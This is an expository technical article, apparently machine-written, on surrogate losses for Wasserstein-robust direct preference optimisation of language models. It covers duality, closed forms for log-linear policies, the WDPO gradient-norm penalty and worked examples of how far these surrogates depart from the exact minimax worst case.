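# Tractable surrogate losses for Wasserstein-robust preference optimisation and how far they depart from the exact minimax problem

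## Preference training and the worst-case objective

Wasserstein-robust preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning language models on human judgements. Ordinary preference training fits a model to the judgements in a dataset. The robust methods also account for people who judge somewhat differently, by minimising the largest average loss the model could incur on any data within a set distance of the training data. Nobody can compute that loss for a large model, so training instead minimises a quantity that is easier to compute but can differ considerably from it.

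### Training on comparisons

The raw material is a set of comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label that records which response a person preferred. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. The usual account of where labels come from is the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns every response a hidden numerical reward $r$ and turns differences in reward into probabilities:

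$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards make the label a coin flip. A difference of 2.2 gives the better response nine labels in ten.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to the labels, then train the language model (the policy, $\pi_\theta$) to earn high reward. This second step also penalises the policy for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before preference training, and a coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty.

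Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, collapsed the two stages into one. Their derivation starts from the policy that best trades reward against drift, which has a known form:

$$\log \pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log Z(x).$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The $Z$ terms cancel. What remains, with the policy under training put in for $\pi_r$, is the margin:

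$$m = \beta\,\big(\Delta_w - \Delta_l\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x).$$

Each $\Delta$ is the difference between a response's log-probability under the policy and under the reference.

A positive margin means that the policy has moved, relative to the reference, towards the response the person preferred. The loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) on one comparison is the negative log-probability of the label:

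$$\ell = -\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m}).$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 25 and lowered that of the rejected response by 15, the margin is $0.1 \times 40 = 4$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.018$. Before training, when the policy equalled the reference, the margin was 0 and the loss 0.693. If the label were reversed, the margin after training would be −4 and the loss 4.018.

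The slope of this curve will matter as much as its height. The loss falls as the margin grows, at a rate of $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.018 at a margin of 4, 0.5 at zero and 0.98 at −4. Comparisons that the policy already gets right by a wide margin therefore have almost no effect on its training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

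### When the judges change

DPO assumes that the people who use the model share the labellers' preferences. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail, using a prompt from someone who is stressed at work and wants advice. One response reassures them that they're doing great and encourages them to breathe and be kind to themselves, while the other suggests prioritising tasks, taking breaks and talking to their manager. If the training population mostly prefers comfort, DPO trains the model to give comfort, even if the deployment population mostly wants practical advice. This change in preferences between training and deployment is called a preference shift.

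Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of labellers prefer the comforting response but only 20% of users do. DPO minimises its loss on the labellers with a margin of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ in favour of comfort, which gives an average loss of 0.325 on the labellers and 1.863 on the users. A policy that had learnt nothing from this comparison would have a loss of 0.693 on both.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, count changes in users' prompts and in the proportions of different user groups as shifts, along with changes in labels. The stress example could be classed as either a change in labels or a change in the mix of two groups, depending on whether the data record who gave each label.

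### The Wasserstein ball and the minimax problem

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces a single data distribution with a set of distributions and seeks the decision with the best worst-case performance over that set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. For preference data, the set should contain the training distribution and all distributions reasonably near it, so defining the set requires a measure of distance between distributions.

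The Wasserstein distance builds one from a transport cost, the chosen price of changing one comparison into another. Let $d(z,z')$ be the distance between comparisons $z$ and $z'$, and let the price be that distance raised to a power $p \ge 1$. Then

$$W_p(P,Q) = \left(\inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\right)^{1/p}.$$

Each $\gamma$ is a plan for turning $P$ into $Q$ that specifies how much probability to move from each comparison to every other. The infimum selects the plan with the least total movement, and a larger $p$ weights long moves more heavily relative to short ones.

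The $p$-th root in the Wasserstein distance is easy to omit. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) warn that the cost without the root is $W_p^p$, not $W_p$. Xu and colleagues omit the root from their definition, although the duality theorem they later use requires it. This slip changes the meaning of the radius. With $p=2$, limiting the unrooted cost to 0.01 limits the distance to 0.1.

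The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution $Q$ with $W_p(Q,\hat P_n) \le \rho$, where $\hat P_n$ puts equal weight on each of the $n$ training comparisons. Robust DPO then solves

$$\min_\theta \;\; \max_{Q:\, W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

The inner maximum is the exact worst case. The minimax problem is usually described as a game in which an adversary inspects the policy and then picks the distribution in the ball that maximises its loss, while training minimises that maximum loss.

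The stress example is small enough to solve. Let the only possible change be a flipped label, at a price of 1, with $p = 1$. Turning the labellers into the users means flipping 70% of the labels, so the two populations lie 0.7 apart. The best margin in favour of comfort, and the resulting losses, depend on the radius:

| Radius | Best margin | Loss on labellers | Loss on users |
|---|---|---|---|
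| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 2.20 | 0.325 | 1.863 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.551 | 0.835 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.3 is too small to include the users, yet training against it cuts their loss by more than half. At 0.7 the ball includes them, and the robust policy learns nothing from the comparison, which protects the users but leaves the labellers worse off.

The other common choice is a ball built from Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) points out that such a ball contains only distributions supported on the training comparisons, so its adversary can reweight those comparisons but cannot alter them or add new ones. The divergence also ignores how close two data points are. In the paper's example, a washed-out photograph is closer to an almost black picture (2.33) than to its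 own original (5.05) under Kullback-Leibler divergence, but closer to the original under Wasserstein distance (30.7 against 84.0).

Suppose the adversary can change the text of the comparison with margin 4 but not its label, and that moving the comparison's features (the numbers that represent its text) by one unit can lower the margin by 2. Let the distance be the length of the move, with $p=2$ and $\rho=1$. If the adversary shifts the whole comparison by one unit, the margin falls to 2 and the loss rises from 0.018 to 0.127. Shifting a quarter of the probability by two units uses the same budget, because $\sqrt{\tfrac14 \times 2^2} = 1$, but the shifted quarter then has a margin of 0 and the average loss rises to 0.187. Moving a small share of the probability a long way can therefore raise the loss more than moving all of it a short way, though neither of these distributions is the worst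 in the ball.

### From the worst case to a surrogate

Minimax problems are common in machine learning, and the usual method alternates between a gradient descent step for one player and an ascent step for the other. Generative adversarial networks are trained this way, with one network producing fake images and another learning to detect them. Both players are networks, so both have parameters that gradient steps can adjust.

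In robust DPO, the adversary chooses a probability distribution over prompts, response pairs and labels. Xu and colleagues observe that this distribution, unlike the policy, has no parameters, so gradient steps cannot update it. Estimating a stochastic gradient under the adversary's distribution would also require comparisons sampled from it, but the dataset contains only comparisons from the training distribution. Kuhn and colleagues describe the same obstacle in general terms, noting that the inner maximisation typically ranges over infinitely many variables. Duality can recast this maximisation as a separate search around each training comparison, but each search is still hard for a large network.

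Practical methods therefore train on a surrogate, a computable loss that replaces the exact worst-case loss. The best-known surrogate, from Xu and colleagues' Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), is the DPO loss plus a penalty on its gradient with respect to the input. The gap is the exact worst-case loss minus the surrogate's value at the same policy and radius. It is positive when the surrogate understates the worst-case loss and negative when the surrogate overstates it.

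Plain DPO loss is the crudest surrogate, and the margin-4 comparison gives a lower bound on its gap from the exact worst-case loss. The DPO loss is 0.018, but some distribution in the ball reaches 0.187, so the gap is at least 0.169. If a surrogate were too low by the same amount for every policy, it would still have the same minimiser as the exact problem. If the gap varies between policies, training can favour those whose worst-case loss the surrogate underestimates most.

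The choice of transport cost, the local approximation, the implementation and the finite data each introduce error. The gap between the surrogate and the exact minimax problem includes the error from the local approximation, and also the implementation error if the surrogate is defined as the loss the code actually minimises. Even if this gap were zero, the errors from the transport cost and the finite data would remain.

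The transport cost determines which shifts count as small, and better optimisation cannot correct a badly chosen cost. When flipping a label had a transport cost of 1, the users in the stress example were at a distance of 0.7. If the cost rules out flips and counts only changes to the text, the adversary has to rewrite each response into the other to produce the same shift, which may then lie far outside the ball. Zhu and colleagues call the cost "a modelling choice, not a numerical detail". Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of optimisation models, cautions that the cost may not match what people regard as similar.

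The local approximation evaluates the adversary's options using the slope of the loss at the training comparisons. In the margin-4 example, the loss rises at a rate of 0.018 per unit of lost margin where the comparison starts, so a surrogate built from that slope does not account for the rate of 0.5 where the shifted quarter ends up.

The implementation departs further from the exact minimax problem. A language model receives text as integer tokens, and one cannot differentiate with respect to an integer, so Xu and colleagues differentiate with respect to the vectors that the embedding layer produces from the tokens. They also penalise the square of the gradient's length instead of the length itself, because the original penalty is too noisy on the small batches that each processor handles in large-scale training.

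The centre of the ball depends on which $n$ training comparisons were sampled. Kuhn and colleagues note that if the radius shrinks to zero as the sample converges to the true distribution, the robust problem reduces to the ordinary one. This is appropriate when sampling error is the only concern. But hiring more labellers from the same population does not reduce the distance between their preferences and the users', so a radius meant to cover preference shift has to stay fixed as $n$ grows.

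## Stating the exact problem and solving it where possible

The exact worst case is undefined until a transport cost is chosen. Duality can then yield exact solutions for policies that are linear in fixed features, but no exact solution is known for transformer policies.

### Choosing the transport cost

The transport cost can measure changes to the prompt, the responses or the label. For the text, the most literal choice is to count the tokens that change. Every distribution in the ball then consists of real text, but adding the word "not" counts no more than swapping in a synonym. Altering a comparison at all also has a transport cost of at least 1, so with order $p=2$ (the exponent in the Wasserstein distance) and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can alter at most 1% of the comparisons.

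Distances between embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent text, can be arbitrarily small, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. However, most points between two embeddings correspond to no text, so the ball includes comparisons that nobody could write down. Jian and Yang use embedding distance for the prompt alone. Their transport cost is half the squared distance between prompt embeddings, and it is infinite for any change to the responses. The adversary can therefore change only the prompt, and a shift towards new kinds of response lies outside the ball at every radius. Because of the half and the square, a budget of 0.02 under this cost corresponds to an order-2 radius of 0.2.

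Most of the theory uses fixed features, which are numbers that a formula or a frozen model computes from a prompt and a response. Differences in the text that the features do not capture add nothing to the distance, but they also cannot change the loss if the policy depends only on the features. Using features from layers that are still training causes a problem, because the distances then change along with the policy, and so does the set of distributions the policy is meant to be robust to.

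For labels, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, add a separate price to the distance between features:

$$d\big((v,y),(v',y')\big) = \lVert v-v'\rVert + c\,\mathbf{1}[y\neq y'].$$

They interpret $c$ as how much one trusts the training labels. Setting $c$ to infinity assumes that the features fully determine the label and that the labels contain no errors, an assumption they consider untenable in most applications. It is especially hard to defend for preferences, since two careful people can read the same pair of responses and disagree about which is better.

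Even if $c$ is infinite, the adversary can still reverse a judgement if it can rewrite each response into the other, as in the stress example. This would move the data only a short distance when the two responses are nearly identical, and much further when they are very different.

In the theory behind WDPO, Xu and colleagues use a single, unspecified metric on the joint space of prompt, two responses and label. Their results hold for a range of metrics, so a radius does not correspond to any particular preference shift until someone chooses a metric. The joint space also contains every judgement twice, because "A is better than B" can appear as the pair (A, B) with label 1 or the pair (B, A) with label 0. The loss is the same for both records, but any metric must put them a positive distance apart, so differences in how judgements are recorded can use up part of the transport budget.

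### Duality and the transport price

Gao and Kleywegt proved that the worst case over a Wasserstein ball equals the solution of a much smaller problem:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(z;\theta)] \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\rho^p+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\sup_{z}\Big[\ell(z;\theta)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)^p\Big]\right\}.$$

The left side is a search over distributions. On the right, the only unknown shared across the training comparisons is a single number, $\lambda$. A penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost replaces the fixed limit on how far the adversary can move the data. For each training comparison $z_i$, the adversary looks for the replacement $z$ with the highest loss after subtracting this penalty. When $\lambda$ is high, the best replacement is close to $z_i$. As $\lambda$ falls, more distant replacements become worthwhile. The term $\lambda\rho^p$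 stops the minimisation from choosing an arbitrarily large $\lambda$.

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) give a shorter proof in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that shows where the formula comes from. Let $V(r)$ be the worst-case loss when the adversary has a budget of $r=\rho^p$. $V$ is nondecreasing and concave in $r$. It is concave because the adversary can take two plans with different budgets and apply each to half of the probability mass. The combined plan uses the average of the two budgets and achieves the average of the two losses, so the best plan at the average budget achieves at least that loss.

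The worst-case loss is a concave function of the budget $r$, so it is the lower envelope of its tangent lines. The tangent with slope $\lambda$ has height $\lambda r$ plus an intercept. The intercept is the largest value the adversary can achieve with no budget limit when a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of movement is subtracted from the loss. Without a shared budget, moving one comparison doesn't restrict how the others can move, so the problem splits into $n$ separate problems. Minimising over $\lambda$ then selects the tangent at the actual budget, and the optimal $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst-case loss would rise if the budget grew slightly.

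Zhang and colleagues assume nothing about the shape of the loss or the cost. They need only a technical condition that lets them exchange the expectation and the supremum. A finite training set satisfies this condition, since one can choose a near-best replacement for each comparison in turn. Several earlier proofs required the data to lie in a convex region and the loss to consist of concave pieces. The extra generality is useful here because the DPO loss is convex in the margin and a set of token sequences is not a convex region. Even a worst case over real text has an exact dual, but the supremum inside it is hard to compute.

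The theorem of Gao and Kleywegt comes with a growth condition. For some reference point $z_0$, the loss must satisfy

$$\limsup_{d(z,z_0)\to\infty}\frac{\ell(z;\theta)-\ell(z_0;\theta)}{d(z,z_0)^p}<\infty,$$

so that it does not eventually outgrow the cost. If it does, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius, because the adversary can send a tiny amount of probability far enough away to do unlimited damage. A squared-error loss on unbounded data has this problem at order 1 but not at order 2. The DPO loss grows at most in proportion to the fall in the margin, so it satisfies the condition at every order if the margin is linear in the features. Xu and colleagues secure the condition more simply, by assuming that the data space and the loss are both bounded.

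### Log-linear policies and logistic regression

The policies in Xu and colleagues' theorems are log-linear. Each response has a fixed feature vector $\psi(x,y)$, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))$. Suppose the reference policy has the same form with parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so the normalising sums cancel and the margin becomes

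$$m=\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top v,\qquad v=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l).$$

With this margin, $\log(1+e^{-m})$ is the loss of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label from numerical features. Here the features are the feature difference $v$, and the weights are $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. Results on Wasserstein-robust logistic regression therefore apply directly to this version of robust DPO.

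Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues solved the order-1 problem. When labels cannot change and features can take any value, the exact worst case is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(1+e^{-m_i})+\rho L,\qquad L=\beta\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert.$$

This follows from the dual, which subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit the features move. Moving them by one unit lowers the margin by at most $L$, and so raises the loss by at most $L$. If $\lambda<L$, the adversary can raise the loss by more than the penalty with every further unit once the margin is very negative, so the supremum is infinite. If $\lambda\ge L$, no move raises the loss by more than its penalty, so every comparison stays where it is. The smallest penalty that keeps the dual objective finite is therefore $\lambda=L$, which adds $\rho L$ to the mean loss.

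The norm in $L$ is the dual of the norm that the transport cost uses to measure movement, so Euclidean distance gives the Euclidean norm. If the cost counts only the largest change in any single feature, $L$ becomes the sum of the absolute weights, which some regression methods use as a penalty to push weights to exactly zero. Under Euclidean distance, $L$ grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ if the cost covers the two responses' features separately rather than their difference, because the adversary can then move both at once.

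The penalty $\rho L$ depends on the policy's distance from the reference, but not on the data. It is 2 in the running example, where the margin is 4, the slope $L$ is 2 and the radius $\rho$ is 1. Adding it to the DPO loss of 0.018 gives an exact worst-case loss of 2.018. A coefficient of $\beta=0.1$ and a parameter change of length 20 would give a slope of 2.

No distribution reaches an average loss of 2.018. If the adversary moves 10% of the probability by 10 units, the average loss is 1.616. Moving 1% by 100 units gives 1.978, and moving 0.1% by 1,000 units gives 2.014. Gao and Kleywegt describe the same pattern in a simpler example, where the adversary gets closer to the worst case by moving less probability farther, but never reaches it.

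These moves need unbounded features, but Xu and colleagues assume that every feature vector has length at most 1, so a feature difference has length at most 2. The running example fits this limit only if its feature difference has length exactly 2 and points in the same direction as the policy's weights. The longest possible move is then 4 units, to the exact opposite of the original difference. At order 1, the adversary does best by moving a quarter of the probability there, which gives a worst-case loss of 1.018. The formula's 2.018 is therefore only an upper bound, and it overstates the increase over the DPO loss by a factor of two.

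The problem is easy to solve by hand for one comparison with bounded features, but not in general. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) note that robust logistic regression becomes intractable when the distributions must stay within a compact (closed and bounded) set, although a decomposition algorithm can still handle it. The simple formula therefore does not give the exact worst case under the assumptions of WDPO's theory.

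When changing a label counts as a finite distance, the order-1 problem no longer reduces to a single penalty, but it is still a convex program that standard software can solve. In the 2015 experiments, the largest instance had 1,000 training samples and took 9.2 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds for ordinary logistic regression. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) offers a faster iterative method for this case and describes the case as more relevant in practice. In the running example, with unbounded features, reversing the label adds 4 to the loss, while each unit of feature movement adds at most 2. Label changes therefore help the order-1 adversary only if each one counts as less than 2 units of movement.

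Later work has extended the closed forms to more losses. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, collect earlier results and weaken their assumptions. At order 1, the worst case equals the mean loss plus radius times slope for many losses whose steepest slope persists far from the data. At a higher order $p$, they write the loss as $f^p$ for a non-negative function $f$ and give conditions under which the worst case is

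$$\left[\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i)^p\right)^{1/p}+\rho L_f\right]^p,$$

where $L_f$ bounds how fast $f$ can rise. At order 2 this suits squared error, for which $f$ is the absolute error and keeps the same slope however far one goes. It does not give the exact value for the DPO loss. That loss grows only linearly, so its square root flattens out and the expression is at best an upper bound. Order 2 is also the order on which WDPO bases its surrogate, so the exact value there has to come from the dual.

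### Solving the running example at order 2

In the running example, the dual involves only two numbers. Movement across the policy's direction costs something without changing the margin, so the adversary moves straight against that direction. After a move of $t$ units the margin is $4-2t$, and with $\rho=1$ the exact worst case is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\lambda+\max_{t\ge 0}\Big[\log(1+e^{2t-4})-\lambda t^2\Big]\right\}.$$

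The optimal value of $\lambda$ is 0.25. The expression in square brackets then has two equal peaks of height 0.0197, at $t=0.085$ and $t=3.915$, with a dip between them at $t=2$. The exact worst case is therefore $0.25+0.0197\approx0.270$.

If the multiplier were above 0.25, only the short move would be worthwhile and most of the budget would go unused. If it were below 0.25, the adversary would do best to move all the probability the long distance, which would far exceed the budget. At 0.25 the two moves are equally good, so the adversary can split the probability between them to make the total transport cost exactly 1. If $q$ is the share that travels far, then $q\times3.915^2+(1-q)\times0.085^2=1$, which gives $q\approx0.065$.

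| Share of probability | Distance moved | Margin afterwards | Loss afterwards | Contribution to average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 3.915 | −3.83 | 3.851 | 0.250 |
| 93.5% | 0.085 | 3.83 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

The adversary moves one comparison in fifteen far enough to reverse it almost completely and barely moves the others. The reversed comparisons account for over 90% of the worst-case loss. If the adversary had to move all the probability mass by the same amount, it could reach a loss of only 0.127. The longest move is just under 4 units, so bounding the features as Xu and colleagues do leaves the order-2 value unchanged, although it halved the order-1 value.

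With a full dataset, the adversary can select which comparisons to move far instead of splitting each one in two. Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst-case distribution exists for $n$ data points, there is one that occupies at most $n+1$ points and splits at most one of the originals. For 1,000 copies of the running example, the adversary could move 64 of them by 3.915 units, split one, and move the remaining 935 by 0.085 units. Margins and feature differences vary in a real dataset, so the adversary can also choose the comparisons that need the least movement to reverse.

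Changing the radius $\rho$ changes how the probability is split between the two peaks, but not where the peaks are. The exact worst-case loss is therefore $0.0197+0.25\rho^2$ for any radius from 0.085 to 3.915, which gives 0.022 at a radius of 0.1 and 1.020 at a radius of 2. When the margin is 2 or less, there is only one peak for any transport penalty, and the adversary's best plan is to move the whole comparison by $\rho$. The adversary splits the probability only when the policy is confident enough that the loss is nearly flat around the training comparison and much steeper farther away.

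This affects which policy is best, as well as how large the worst case is. Keep the feature difference at length 2 and let the policy move by different amounts in its direction. The margin and the slope then rise together, with the margin always twice the slope:

| Margin | Slope $L$ | DPO loss | Exact worst case, order 2, $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.127 | 0.313 |
| 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.047 | 0.246 |
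| 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.018 | 0.270 |
| 6.00 | 3.00 | 0.002 | 0.378 |

The DPO loss falls as the margin increases throughout the table, and would keep falling at larger margins. The exact worst-case loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.04, which solves the full minimax problem for this comparison. Beyond that point, a larger margin slightly reduces the loss on the roughly 93% of the probability that barely moves, but increases it by more on the part that the adversary reverses. At a margin of 4, DPO would push the policy further from the reference, while exact robust training would pull it back. A surrogate that misses the distant peak may therefore push the policy in the wrong direction, even if its value is close to the exact one for less confident policies.

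### Why the solution does not carry over to a transformer

The running example was solvable because a linear margin leaves only one direction to search, and a graph of the loss along that direction shows both peaks. A transformer's margin is a complicated function of every token in the prompt and both responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a search over real text has $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens to consider. A search over embeddings is continuous, but it covers every coordinate of every token's vector, and the loss can have many separate peaks.

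Gradient ascent in such a space stops at a nearby local maximum, which can be far below the global maximum even in one dimension. In the running example with unbounded features and a multiplier of 0.2 on transport cost, gradient ascent from the training comparison stops after 0.11 units, where the net loss (the loss minus the weighted transport cost) is 0.020. The best replacement is nearly 5 units away and has a net loss of 1.003. The dual objective at this multiplier is 1.203, but the local search would give 0.220.

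When the inner search is exact, every value of the dual multiplier gives an upper bound on the worst case, and a poor choice only makes the bound looser. The search error removes this guarantee, as the figure of 0.220 is below the exact worst case of 0.270. Minimising over the multiplier would then favour the values at which the search had missed the most.

The closed form for order 1 avoids the search around each comparison, but it requires the steepest slope that persists far from the data. For a log-linear policy, this slope is the length of a weight vector. For a transformer, finding the steepest slope anywhere requires searching the whole input space. The 2017 paper by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues gives exact convex reformulations for linear models and for kernel methods, which are linear in a larger set of fixed features, but only approximations for neural networks.

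Training makes the problem harder because the policy changes at every step, and the optimal replacements and dual multiplier change with it. Chu and colleagues point out that even for a fixed model, the dual is harder to evaluate than a closed form, since each value of the multiplier requires its own inner searches. Jian and Yang call optimising the multiplier at every training step "computationally prohibitive" and hold it fixed instead. WDPO's gradient penalty avoids the inner search.

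## Replacing the worst case with a gradient penalty

WDPO's penalty comes from approximating the loss as linear around each training comparison. The slope is the gradient of the loss with respect to the comparison's features, which software can calculate exactly. The adversary's best plan against a linear loss has a closed form.

### Deriving the penalty

Let $g_i=\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)$ be the gradient at comparison $i$, and suppose the adversary moves that comparison by a vector $\delta_i$. For a short move,

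$$\ell(z_i+\delta_i;\theta)\approx\ell(z_i;\theta)+g_i\cdot\delta_i.$$

At order 2, a ball of radius $\rho$ allows any set of moves whose mean squared length is at most $\rho^2$. The adversary's linearised problem is therefore

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\cdot\delta_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2\le\rho^2.$$

The adversary gains nothing by splitting a comparison's probability mass equally between two places. Moving all of the mass to their midpoint raises the linearised loss by the same amount and uses less of the budget.

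The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits what the adversary can gain:

$$\frac1n\sum_i g_i\cdot\delta_i\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}\;\le\;\rho\,G,\qquad G=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert g_i\rVert^2}.$$

The adversary reaches this limit by moving every comparison along its own gradient, over a distance proportional to the gradient's length: $\delta_i=\rho\,g_i/G$. Adding the gain to the mean loss gives the surrogate,

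$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i;\theta)+\rho\,G.$$

The gradient-norm penalty is the radius times the root mean square length of the gradient. For other orders $p>1$, the same argument works with Hölder's inequality, and the power $p/(p-1)$ replaces the square in $G$.

With a log-linear policy, moving the features changes the margin at a rate of at most $L$, and the loss changes with the margin at a rate of $\sigma(-m)$. The gradient at comparison $i$ therefore has length $L\,\sigma(-m_i)$, and the surrogate becomes

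$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log(1+e^{-m_i})+\rho L\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(-m_i)^2}.$$

The order-1 worst case with unbounded features has a penalty of $\rho L$. The order-2 surrogate multiplies that penalty by an average of $\sigma(-m)$, which is close to zero when the policy agrees confidently with most labels.

The same factor determines how the linearised adversary allocates its budget. For two comparisons with margins of 0 and 4, a slope of $L=2$ and a radius of 0.1, the gradients have lengths 1 and 0.036. The adversary therefore moves the uncertain comparison by 0.141 units, which uses 99.9% of the budget, and the confident one by 0.005.

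### WDPO's training algorithm

Xu and colleagues turn the surrogate into a training loop, which they publish as Algorithm 1. Its inputs are the comparisons, the reference policy, a starting policy, a learning rate $\eta$ and a robustness coefficient $\rho_o$. It repeats four steps until the parameters converge:

1. Calculate the ordinary DPO loss on the data.
2. Calculate the penalty $R=\rho_o\big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\lVert\nabla_z\ell(z;\theta)\rVert^2\big)^{1/2}$.
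3. Add the two to get the approximate WDPO loss.
4. Update the parameters by gradient descent, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta(\text{DPO loss}+R)$.

The penalty contains the gradient of the loss with respect to the data, while the update uses the gradient of the loss plus the penalty with respect to the policy. Computing the update therefore means differentiating through the data gradient. This requires a second pass of differentiation through the network, so each step takes more compute than a DPO step.

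The coefficient $\rho_o$ takes the place of the radius. Xu and colleagues say that it absorbs a factor of $\rho_n/\sqrt n$, where $\rho_n$ is the radius for $n$ comparisons. But the algorithm already averages inside the square root, so the factor should be $\rho_n$ alone. The extra $\sqrt n$ would be right if the root contained a sum. The difference doesn't affect training, because they tune $\rho_o$ by experiment, but it changes the radius inferred from a given coefficient by a factor of 100 when there are 10,000 comparisons. The training code also differs from Algorithm 1 by leaving out the square root, so it uses a squared-gradient penalty: $\rho_o$ times the mean squared length of the gradient.

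### The theorem behind the penalty

Xu and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem from Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization*. The theorem concerns how far the exact worst case exceeds the mean training loss, and compares that excess with the radius times the "variation" of the loss, which for a differentiable loss at order 2 is $G$. If the loss is smooth and the radius is $\rho_n=\rho_0/\sqrt n$, then

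$$\left|\;\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho_n}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)\;-\;\rho_n G\;\right|\;\le\;C\rho_n^2.$$

The same constant $C$ works for every loss in the family, and so for every policy that training might reach. The penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the error like $1/n$, so with enough data the error becomes negligible compared with the penalty. The minimum values of the surrogate and the exact problem therefore differ by a term of order $1/n$.

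Smoothness here means that, everywhere in the space, the gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved. Log-linear policies with bounded parameters satisfy this. Gao and colleagues also cover losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks, whose units have a corner in their output at zero. For these losses they require the true distribution to have bounded density near the kinks, and the gradient at every point to exceed a fixed fraction of its root mean square. The DPO loss does not easily meet the second requirement, because its gradient almost vanishes on confident comparisons.

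Their worked example is a two-layer network with leaky ReLU units, bounded weights and bounded inputs. They give an error of order $d\,d_1/n$, ignoring logarithms, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $d_1$ is the width of the first layer. A text of 200 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token has $d\approx819{,}000$, so a bound of this order would be of little use for a language model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

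Points in the data space must also be able to move by arbitrarily small amounts. The main theorem assumes a vector space, and its extension to other metric spaces excludes isolated points. If the transport cost counts changed tokens, every text is an isolated point because the nearest different text is one unit away, so the loss has no slope at any text. Using distance between embeddings as the cost avoids this problem.

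The penalty leaves out label flips for a similar reason. If a flip counts as a distance $c$, the adversary can flip a share $\rho^2/c^2$ of the labels. Its gain is then proportional to $\rho^2$, which puts it in the theorem's error term. In the running example with $c=1$ and a radius of 0.1, flipping 1% of the labels would add 0.04 to the average loss, while the gradient penalty is 0.0036.

### A shrinking radius and a fixed one

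Gao and colleagues explain that, at finite orders above 1, the condition $\rho_n=\rho_0/\sqrt n$ controls how far the adversary can move a sample. Each of $n$ comparisons carries probability $1/n$, so at order 2, moving one of them by $t$ units uses $t^2/n$ of a squared budget of $\rho_0^2/n$. An adversary that uses the entire budget on one whole comparison can therefore move it only $\rho_0$ units, and the theorem requires $\rho_0$ to be smaller than some constant. Over such short distances, the tangent line approximates the loss well.

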